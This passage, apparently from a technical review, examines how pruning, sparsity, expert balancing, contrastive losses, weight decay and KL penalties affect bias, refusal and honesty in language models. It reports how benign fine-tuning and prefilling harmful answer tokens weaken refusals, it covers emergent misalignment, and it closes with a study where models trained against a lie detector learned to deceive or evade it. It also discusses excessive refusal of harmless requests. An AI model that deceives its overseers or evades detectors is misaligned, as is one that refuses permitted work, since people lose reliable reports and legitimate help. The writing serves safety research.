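| Llama, SparseGPT, free | 86 | 92 | 101 | 71 |
| Llama, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68 | 84 | 99 | 90 |
| Qwen, Wanda, free | 90 | 94 | 77 | 58 |
| Qwen, Wanda, 2:4 | 83 | 87 | 89 | 75 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, free | 93 | 97 | 78 | 67 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 85 | 91 | 92 | 58 |

Qwen kept about 90 percent of its knowledge under free pruning but less than 80 percent of its safety score. Llama's safety score hardly changed, even when its knowledge fell by more than a third. Across 17 compressed models, including some compressed by other methods, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and safety. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. But the Qwen results alone show that a model can lose safety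 even when it keeps most of its knowledge.

The 2:4 pattern damaged Qwen's knowledge more than free pruning did but left it with a higher safety score. Part of the reason may be that a model can score as safe when it is simply unable to carry out a harmful request. Under Wanda, Qwen's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 87 to 76 percent with free pruning and to 39 percent with the 2:4 pattern. Llama's high safety scores may also partly reflect inability, because under 2:4 Wanda it kept only 44 percent of its instruction-following score.

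*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness in pruned models, but not refusal or truthfulness. Under 2:4 Wanda pruning, which removes half the weights, Llama-3.1-8B's fairness score rose from 36 to 72 percent, while its ethics score fell from 81 to 60 percent and its robustness score from 72 to 47 percent. The higher fairness score probably doesn't mean that pruning made the model treat people better.

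With this pruning method, the model kept 73 percent of its original ethics score in one study and 72 percent in the other. But its fairness score doubled in one and fell by 6 percent in the other. Both studies used TrustLLM tests but averaged the results differently. They also used different sample text to choose which weights to delete, Wikipedia articles in one and a web crawl in the other.

The choice of sample text can have a large effect. When von Rad and colleagues used reasoning problems instead of web text, the pruned Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 37 to 55 percent. The pruning rule matters too. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a measure of bias to SparseGPT's rule, and in all three model families tested, the pruned models gave fewer unsafe responses than models pruned to the same sparsity with ordinary SparseGPT. An L1 penalty uses neither sample text nor a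 separate deletion rule, so it may not have the same effects as these pruning methods.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made language models sparse during training to make them easier to understand. They used a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of a penalty with a coefficient. After each AdamW update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

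They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still perform it. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

One circuit in a sparse model counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This shows how sparsity could help expose a hidden fault.

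The experiments did not measure bias, refusal or honesty, and a model trained only on code would be poorly suited to such tests. Gao and colleagues mention refusal and deception only as possible subjects for future work. They also report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so training one large enough to behave like a chat model would be expensive.

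*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights and finds that people can often interpret them in sparse models. It doesn't examine how the models treat people. One of its comparisons uses a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories. Researchers could run a basic test for stereotypes on such a pair, for example by checking how often each model continues a story about a nurse with "she".

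### Balancing work among experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Without some form of balancing, the router tends to favor a small group of experts, and the rest learn little. The usual remedy is the load-balancing loss

$$R_{\text{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives to that expert, and $\alpha$ is the coefficient.

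Suppose there are two experts and each token goes to one of them. Expert 1 receives 90 percent of the tokens, and the average probabilities match, so the sum is

$$2\,(0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1) = 1.64$$

An even split would give 1. Because $f_i$ is a count, training can lower the loss only by changing the probabilities. Moving 0.1 of the average probability from expert 1 to expert 2 lowers the sum by $2 \times (0.9 - 0.1) \times 0.1 = 0.16$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this move lowers the total loss as long as it raises the main loss by less than 0.0016.

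The formula ignores what the tokens are. Suppose 90 percent of them are English and go to expert 1, and the other 10 percent are Swahili and go to expert 2. Evening out the load would require moving 40 of every 100 tokens from expert 1 to expert 2, and four-fifths of expert 2's tokens would then be English. *LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the standard loss pushes a model to use all its experts equally regardless of the input.

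The coefficient seems to have little effect on ordinary performance tests. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 pretraining runs, some of which compared coefficients of 0.01 and 0.0001. The two values gave similar losses in most configurations. DeepSeek's coefficient for V4 is at the low end of this range.

Removing the balancing loss isn't necessarily better. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) compared the loss with a method that balances the experts by adjusting the router's scores directly. A model with 10.3 billion weights averaged 66.3 percent on seven benchmarks with the balancing loss and 64.3 percent with the alternative. However, they note that strong balancing can harm performance when it conflicts with specialization.

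Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026) tested this conflict directly in *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*. Their method steers each category of data toward particular experts by adding a bonus to the router's scores for those experts. This can give a language with little training data a larger share of the experts than of the data. In their main multilingual experiment, 86 percent of the tokens were English, 10 percent Korean, 2.7 percent Urdu and 0.85 percent Swahili.

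They then varied the balancing coefficient in a model with 3 billion weights. They compared each steered model with an unsteered one trained with the same coefficient. The table shows how much steering changed the average validation loss on Korean, Urdu and Swahili (a larger reduction is better). The strong bonus faded to zero by the end of training.

| Balancing coefficient | Weak steering | Strong steering |
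|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.18% | −1.26% |
| 0.001 | −0.42% | −1.26% |
| 0.01 | −0.18% | −0.43% |

Under strong steering, a coefficient of 0.01 removed about two-thirds of the benefit. The differences under weak steering may be mostly chance. In a related experiment with the same type of model, comparisons for single languages had standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.35 percentage points across seeds.

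This experiment shows that strong balancing can suppress steering, but not that it harms an ordinary model's performance in Swahili. Each steered model is compared with an unsteered model at the same coefficient, so the percentages don't show whether the unsteered models got better or worse at Swahili as the coefficient rose.

Steering can greatly change how a model divides work among its experts. In an unsteered model, Tarun and colleagues disabled the four experts in each layer used most for Swahili, and the loss on Swahili rose by 9 percent. When they disabled the four experts assigned to Swahili in a weakly steered model, it rose by 107 percent. Yet in similar experiments with text, images and audio, steering changed the balancing loss by at most 0.31 percent, so an engineer who monitored only that loss would hardly notice the reorganization.

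None of these experiments measured how $\alpha$ affects refusal or social bias. The closest result is the earlier finding that strong balancing during fine-tuning made a model worse at following instructions, which can also affect refusal. Refusal might also depend on a few experts, as Swahili did in the steered model, and $\alpha$ could then affect how easily refusal fails. Researchers could test this by training matched models at several values of $\alpha$, giving them the same safety training, and comparing their refusals in English and in languages with little training data.

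### Contrastive losses and the associations in pairs

A contrastive loss trains a model to represent paired items similarly, so the model also learns whatever social patterns the pairs contain. If most training photographs captioned "nurse" show women, the model's representation of "nurse" moves closer to its representations of women.

In their paper on InfoNCE, van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal score for a pair depends on how much more often the two items occur together than they would by chance. For the form of the loss given earlier, this means

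$$\frac{\mathrm{sim}(a,b)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability of finding $a$ and $b$ as a pair, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are their separate probabilities.

Suppose that half of all the photographs show women, but 90 percent of those captioned "nurse" do. Suppose also that the model represents only the person's gender. The ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for women and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for men. The logarithms differ by about 2.2, so with $\tau = 0.1$, the cosine similarity between "nurse" and a photograph is 0.22 higher for women than for men. If women appeared in 90 percent of all the photographs, both ratios would be 1 and "nurse" would have no association with gender.

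Using a model can strengthen a pattern that the model only reproduced from its data. If someone searches for "nurse" and the system ranks photographs by similarity, every photograph of a woman comes before every photograph of a man, so a 90 percent tendency in the data becomes a 100 percent tendency at the top of the results.

Contrastive training can also create such associations without captions. Many image models learn by matching two altered crops of the same photograph. If one crop shows a woman's face and the other shows the kitchen behind her, the loss pulls their representations together. Other photographs of women in kitchens would reinforce the link.

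*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) compared five image models it classed as contrastive with five it classed as non-contrastive, and found more social biases in the contrastive group (p = 0.045). Ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so this p-value corresponds to about 11 of those divisions giving a difference at least as large.

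The result is suggestive, but one of the five models counted as contrastive was BYOL, which pulls matched images together without pushing others apart and so isn't contrastive under the definition used here. With only ten models, moving one to the other group could change the conclusion. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a contrastive loss.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of bias in these models. BYOL and another contrastive model, MoCo, had more biases than a more accurate model trained on labeled images. The least accurate model, which was not contrastive, also had among the most biases.

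Better evidence shows that data alone don't determine a model's biases. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that models trained on the same images could have opposite biases, and that the training objective, architecture and model size each significantly affected bias. Counterfactual changes to the data, similar to the pronoun swaps described earlier, reduced the biases but did not eliminate them. These results show that the choice of loss can matter, but not that contrastive losses are generally worse than others.

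Both studies cover only image models, so they provide no controlled comparison for models that match images to text, or for sentence encoders, which turn sentences into representations for tasks such as search. For image–text models, such a comparison would need at least four training runs with the same architecture. Two would use the original image–caption pairs, one with a contrastive loss and the other with a caption-prediction loss. The other two would use the same two losses on pairs balanced so that each occupation appeared equally often with women and men. Comparing the runs would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data, and repeating all four with several seeds would show whether either effect was larger than chance variation.

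## Refusal and harmful answers after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular task. The model may then refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. A regularizer or auxiliary loss could affect how well a model first learns to refuse, or how much of that learning remains after later fine-tuning. To detect either effect, we need to know how much refusal varies when the loss function stays the same.

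### How easily refusal weakens

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions with answers), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (math word problems) and MedQA (medical questions). Most runs lasted 200 steps and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The researchers then gave each model 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each response complied.

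Of the 138 fine-tuned models, 84 complied at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It offered a plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K instead. The table shows the LoRA results, with 15 fine-tuned versions of each model.

| Model | Compliance before fine-tuning | Compliance after fine-tuning | Versions that rose 10 points or more |
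|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–59.0% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–33.7% | 9 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9–91.7% | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 1.7–23.6% | 4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 0.3–47.6% | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 0.7–35.8% | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 |

Fine-tuning on instruction datasets raised compliance with harmful requests the most, by a median of 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. GSM8K and MedQA usually changed it by only a few points. But GSM8K raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points, so a developer can't assume that fine-tuning on math problems is safe for every model.

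Chance also had a large effect on compliance rates. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with three different seeds, the highest and lowest rates typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. Someone who trained one model with an extra loss term and one without could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the term.

The learning rate is another possible source of error. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate increased harmful answers more in all three models on most tasks. It also usually gave better task accuracy, so a developer who chose the rate by accuracy would tend to pick the one that weakened refusal more.

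An experiment on a loss term therefore has to hold the learning rate fixed, and even that may not be enough for weight decay, which changes the effective learning rate. Learning rate also complicates comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on the instruction datasets raised compliance to between 41 and 84 percent, more than LoRA did in the same two models. But full fine-tuning used a learning rate a tenth of LoRA's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

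### What changes inside the model

A model that refuses less may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or the distinction may remain but influence its answers less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

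They read the activations at two points. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last of the formatting tokens that a chat system adds after the request, where the model computes the first token of its answer. At each point they measured the separation

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score for harmful requests} - \text{mean score for harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

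At the end of the request, all 138 models kept at least 97 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38 percent, compared with 87 percent for the rest. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. Models whose compliance had risen more kept less of the separation (rank correlation −0.87).

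Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the first token of every answer from this position, so some change here is expected. As a check, the researchers built a probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm. This probe also lost separation just before the answer, keeping 58 percent of it in models with weakened refusals and 72 percent in the others. The difference between the two groups was much larger for the harmfulness probe, so general disturbance doesn't explain the whole result.

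The near-perfect separation at the end of the request is partly an artifact, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from new sources, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84 percent of the separation at the end of the request and 46 percent just before the answer. Probes also can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Still, their results suggest that benign fine-tuning mostly preserves the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but weakens its link to the start of the answer.

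### Weight decay before safety training

Weight decay has little time to act during a short fine-tuning run. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0002, 200 steps shrink a weight by about 0.4 percent. In LoRA, decay applies only to the added weights, so it pulls the model slightly back toward its original behavior. Pretraining lasts far longer, and its decay setting could affect how well a model later learns to refuse.

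Han and colleagues included this question in their study of weight decay and later learning. They compared 33 pretrained models:

| Model | Training tokens per weight | Weight decay settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | Nine, from 0.0001 to 10 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion weights | 20 | Nine, from 0.0001 to 10 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion weights | 20 | 0.1 and 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion weights | 20 | Ten, from 0.1 to 1.0 |
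| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion weights | 140 | 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 |

For the safety task, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 examples of safe responses. Each model then answered 100 prompts, and a separate model scored how harmful the answers were.

Han and colleagues conclude that models pretrained with a weight decay above the usual 0.1 did better after fine-tuning, including on the safety task. This conclusion applies only to models that had reached a reasonable validation loss, since extreme settings such as 10 badly damaged pretraining. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter summary of the work, also lists safety among the settings with "consistent evidence", but gives no figure for the size of the effect.

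This is the most direct evidence that a pretraining regularizer can affect later safety training, but it rests on one safety dataset and 100 prompts. The evidence on reasoning is stronger. The researchers pretrained nine more models with different combinations of weight decay and learning rate and fine-tuned them on six reasoning datasets. They also fine-tuned 216 models on two of those datasets with different learning rates, batch sizes and decay settings. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay consistently did better. The researchers did not repeat these checks for the safety task, so a different learning rate might have changed that result.

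They also looked for changes inside the models that might explain the benefit, and found three:

- Stronger decay made it easier for linear probes to identify the sentiment of a movie review or the topic of a news article.
- It lowered the rank of the attention layers' key–query products, as the low-rank theory predicts. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank, but the usual 0.1 left it nearly full.
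- It reduced overfitting to the pretraining data.

Han and colleagues present these findings only as potential explanations. A change that accompanies better learning may not cause it. Even if stronger decay helped a model separate harmful requests from harmless ones, as the first finding might suggest, the model might not refuse more often. The models that Cao and colleagues studied still separated the two well at the end of the request but complied with the harmful ones anyway.

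Han and colleagues note that the ability to learn new information often comes with forgetting old information. They measured harmfulness right after safety training, not after further fine-tuning. If stronger weight decay helps a model learn to refuse, it might also make that training easier to undo by fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction data. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the same safety-trained models on ordinary instructions and checking which ones still refuse.

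### Emergent misalignment and the KL penalty

The KL penalty and feature-distance penalty should limit such changes, since both increase the loss when a model departs from its original state. Kaczér and colleagues tested them against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. They asked the model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

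The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers with a coefficient of 0.1 for the KL penalty and 1.0 for the feature-distance penalty. "Same subject" means questions like those in the training data.

| Training data | Other subjects: no penalty | KL | Feature distance | Same subject: no penalty | KL | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.98 |
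| Law | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 22.03 |
| Medicine | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 51.27 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 17.70 |

The KL penalty cut misaligned answers on other subjects by more than 90 percent in every case. Incoherent answers also became rarer, falling from 22.7 to 2.3 percent after training on the legal data, so the penalty didn't reduce misalignment by making the answers incoherent. In a 32-billion-weight version of the model trained on the legal data, the penalty lowered misalignment from 40.8 to 5.8 percent.

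Each figure comes from a single run. For the KL penalty on the legal data at a coefficient of 0.1, Kaczér and colleagues report 2.21 percent in the main comparison and 2.96 percent in a comparison of coefficients. That difference is much smaller than the drop from 25 percent.

The penalty also made the models less harmful on the subject they had trained on, so it worked partly by stopping them from learning the data. A lower coefficient sometimes avoided this. With the code data, a coefficient of 0.03 cut misaligned answers on other subjects from 4.0 to 0.5 percent while barely changing those about code. With the legal data, the same coefficient lowered misalignment on other subjects only to 18.4 percent. Raising it to 0.1 almost eliminated that misalignment but also cut harmful legal answers by more than half.

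The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any of five coefficients from 0.01 to 1.0. It also had little effect on how well the models learned the harmful examples, which suggests that it was too weak to constrain the models. A much larger coefficient might work, so this result is poor evidence against feature-distance penalties in general.

To measure how much the penalties interfere with learning, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with redefined operators. In the first version, the plus and multiplication signs swapped meanings. The model answered 30 percent of the questions correctly without a penalty, 29.4 percent with the feature-distance penalty, and none with the KL penalty at 0.1. On the two harder versions, the KL penalty reduced scores from 34 to 1 percent and from 38 to 0 percent.

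Learning other tasks was less of a problem. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the model scored 48 percent with the KL penalty and 37 percent without it. The penalty also raised the score on questions in Faroese from 41.6 to 44.6 percent. In a reinforcement learning experiment on math problems, training raised accuracy from 66 to 91 percent without a penalty and to 88 percent with a coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1.0, accuracy fell from 66 to 61 percent.

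Given these results, someone who tunes the coefficient by task accuracy would probably lower it or remove the penalty for an unusual task such as the altered arithmetic. The accuracy score would not show that they had also removed a protection against harmful answers. The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment can spread after only a little further training without the penalty.

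Adding selected safe examples to the training data worked better than either penalty. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. Adding 5 percent of such examples to the legal data cut misaligned answers on other subjects to 0.8 percent and had little effect on learning the legal data or the altered arithmetic. At first, many of the selected examples were refusals, and the model gave more incoherent answers to general questions. Filtering out those refusals improved the results.

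### Why a uniform penalty can miss refusal

Kaczér and colleagues calculated the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data, which is the simplest method. If the data consist of recipes, the penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the original only on recipes, and not on requests for help with a robbery. It can therefore protect refusal only indirectly, by limiting changes to weights that the model uses both to write recipes and to refuse harmful requests.

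Even when the data include harmful requests, refusal may depend on only the first few tokens of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96 percent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the instructions, but to only 2 percent when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

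The researchers also started the safety-trained model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it continued harmfully in 42 percent of cases. They then measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models at each position in harmful answers. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

A simple calculation shows why this is a problem for a uniform penalty. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens. Fine-tuning lowers the probability that its first token begins a refusal from 90 to 10 percent, moves the rest to a token that begins compliance, and changes nothing else. The divergence at the first token is

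$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.76$$

The divergence averages only 0.006 over all 300 tokens. With a coefficient of 0.1, an improvement of 0.0006 in the average main loss would offset the penalty for this change. A harmless change of style that produced a divergence of 0.05 at every token would incur a penalty over eight times as large.

Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that constrains the first five tokens more strongly. It multiplies the ordinary gradient for each training token $y_t$ by

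$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \left(p_\theta(y_t)/p_{\theta_0}(y_t)\right)^{\beta_t}}$$

where $p_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the token, $p_{\theta_0}(y_t)$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1. As the model in training becomes more confident in the token than the original was, the weight falls.

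They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If training has raised the probability of the answer's third token from 1 to 50 percent, that token's weight is 0.0008, and further learning there almost stops. The same increase at the tenth token gives a weight of 0.81, so learning continues nearly as before.

The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that were harmful after fine-tuning, and the model's score on the new task. Before fine-tuning, 1.5 percent of its answers were harmful.

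| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers: ordinary loss | Harmful answers: constrained loss | Task score: ordinary loss | Task score: constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constrained loss protected refusal in every case but lowered GSM8K scores by about four points. When Gemma-1.1-7B was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the constrained loss reduced its rate of harmful answers from 82 to 2 percent. Benign fine-tuning hardly weakened that model's refusals even without the constraint, so adding it could make little difference.

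The loss from Qi and colleagues did less well in later tests on another model. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with harmful examples making up 10 percent of the data. With the loss, the model still gave unsafe answers to 80 percent of the requests in HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, compared with 94.5 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. Its math accuracy was 56 percent instead of 82. Wang and colleagues were comparing the loss with their own method, but the result still gives reason to doubt that one set of constraints suits every model.

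### Penalties on selected tokens

Wang and colleagues used token identity to choose which tokens to constrain. They compared a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful requests and found the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. These included "cannot", but also ordinary tokens such as "I" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens during generation in Qwen2.5-7B cut the rate of unsafe answers from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, and blocking them increased the rate to 41.5 percent. Doing the same to random tokens had little effect.

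Their method applies a KL penalty only to these tokens. They built it up in steps on a task of classifying news articles by topic, again with 10 percent harmful examples. Each row of the table after the second adds one change to the row above. StrongREJECT is another test of how models respond to harmful requests.

| Penalty during fine-tuning | Unsafe on HarmBench | Unsafe on StrongREJECT | News accuracy |
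|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 83.7% | 89.9% |
| KL penalty on all tokens | 73.0% | 36.7% | 89.3% |
| Only on the selected tokens | 69.0% | 25.9% | 88.5% |
| More weight on the most important of them | 51.5% | 18.9% | 89.2% |
| Reference partly ignores the user's request | 10.5% | 6.7% | 88.7% |
| That change fades later in the answer | 13.5% | 5.8% | 89.1% |

Restricting the penalty to selected tokens cut unsafe answers modestly, by 4 points on HarmBench and 11 on StrongREJECT. The largest drop on HarmBench came from changing the reference model's input. Normally, at each position in a training example, the input is the request and all the earlier tokens of the answer. When those tokens come from a harmful answer, the reference model gives refusal tokens a low probability, so matching that probability does little to preserve refusal.

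To avoid this, Wang and colleagues mixed in predictions from a copy of the reference model that was given the answer so far but not the request. Because they made the changes one after another, the table doesn't show how well this change would work with an ordinary KL penalty on all tokens. Testing that combination would show whether selecting tokens is necessary.

The protection isn't always worth the loss in accuracy. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning left unsafe answers on HarmBench at 8 percent, close to the original 7 percent. The full method lowered them to 6 percent but reduced news accuracy from 90.9 to 88.6 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would remove the penalty. This would have little effect on safety with this dataset but could have a large effect with the next one.

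### Penalties on internal representations and the risk of excessive refusal

A penalty can also target the activations associated with refusal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first found a small set of directions in the original model's activations that mediate refusal. They then trained small modules that edit the activations, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and added the term

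$$R_{\text{refusal}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector before the edit and $\tilde h$ is the same vector after it. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the edited positions in the training data. The full term sums these averages over the edited layers.

Suppose there are two activations and refusal depends only on the first. If an edit changes them by 3 and 4, an ordinary feature-distance penalty is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, while a penalty on only the refusal direction is $3^2 = 9$. If an edit changes them by 0 and 5, the ordinary penalty is still 25, but the refusal-direction penalty is 0. The model can therefore learn a new task without penalty as long as its activations change only along other directions.

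Asif and Amiri report that their method kept the rate of harmful answers comparable to that of the original models, with competitive performance on the new tasks. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced harmful answers more than the other methods they tested on all three safety benchmarks. This result is more promising for activation penalties than that of the general feature-distance penalty, which failed. But the two experiments used different models, data and training methods, so they don't show that targeting refusal directions caused the improvement. The term also uses activations from the fine-tuning data, so with benign data it too protects the response to harmful requests only indirectly.

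Methods called circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, use harmful text directly. One loss term pushes the model's activations on that text away from their original values, so that the model can't continue a harmful answer normally. Another, a feature-distance penalty, keeps its activations on harmless text close to their original values.

Any method that protects or strengthens refusal could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Cao and colleagues' probe results suggest how this might happen. They ran the probes on the original models, using harmful requests from new sources and harmless requests written to sound dangerous. Just before the answer, the probes flagged 97 to 99 percent of the harmful requests but also 47 to 83 percent of the harmless ones. At the end of the request, the probes flagged 1 to 6 percent of the harmless requests but missed 49 to 73 percent of the harmful ones.

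The activations just before the answer therefore seem to be a better indicator of how inclined a model is to refuse than of whether the request is harmful. A penalty that kept them from changing would tend to preserve mistaken refusals as well as justified ones. Ordinary task scores are unlikely to reveal this. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on math problems, movie-review sentiment and news topics, none of which tests whether a model will answer harmless questions such as how to kill a weed or a frozen computer process.

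## Honesty

A chat model that answers every harmless request can still mislead the person who made it. To check for this, it helps to divide honesty into parts that researchers can measure separately:

- Assertion: The model doesn't state things that it has grounds to think false.
- Confidence: The model is as confident in its answers as its accuracy justifies.
- Independence: The model doesn't abandon a correct answer because a user holds a mistaken view.

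A regularizer can improve one aspect of honesty and worsen another. Suppose a model assigns 95 percent probability to each of its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 80 percent of them are right. An engineer then adds a loss term that penalizes high confidence, which lowers the probability to 80 percent without changing any answers. The model's confidence now matches its accuracy.

Suppose also that when a user disagrees, the log-odds of the model's answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall by 2. The original model's probability would drop from 95 to 72 percent, so it would keep its answer, while the regularized model's would drop from 80 to 35 percent, so it would switch to the user's. Real models may not respond to disagreement so uniformly, but a test that measures only confidence could not rule out this effect.

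### Deception and the KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained language models that had an incentive to lie. Each of the 65,000 examples in their dataset contains background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a reply that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The model's instructions contain the relevant facts, so the researchers know what information it has.

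The researchers trained a linear probe as a lie detector on 5 percent of the data, then scored the replies in the rest. A truthful reply was worth 1 point, a lie the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie it missed was worth 2. This scoring simulates human raters who prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth. Finally, they trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on preferences derived from the scores, with a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model.

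When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, about 90 percent of the model's replies were deceptive at penalty coefficients below 0.05, but deception fell toward zero as the coefficient rose. When the detector caught about 90 percent of lies, the coefficient had much less effect, probably because missed lies were too rare for training to favor them.

The scoring may explain why the penalty helped. With the weaker detector, a typical lie scores $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.1$ on average, less than the truth. Lying scores higher than the truth only if the model shifts toward lies that the detector catches less than a third of the time, and a strong KL penalty discourages that shift.

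The penalty preserved the reference model's existing honesty rather than creating it. Cundy and Gleave describe that model as honest, and Llama's developers had trained it to be. But it was probably not perfectly honest, because Cundy and Gleave had fine-tuned it on the preferred replies, and by their figures about a quarter of those would have been lies when the weaker detector was used. If the reference model had lied habitually, the same penalty would have tended to preserve its lying.

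The result also depends on the training algorithm. The researchers repeated the experiment with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of replies instead of replies the model generates during training. With realistic detectors, fewer than 25 percent of the resulting replies were deceptive, and changing the KL coefficient made no significant difference.

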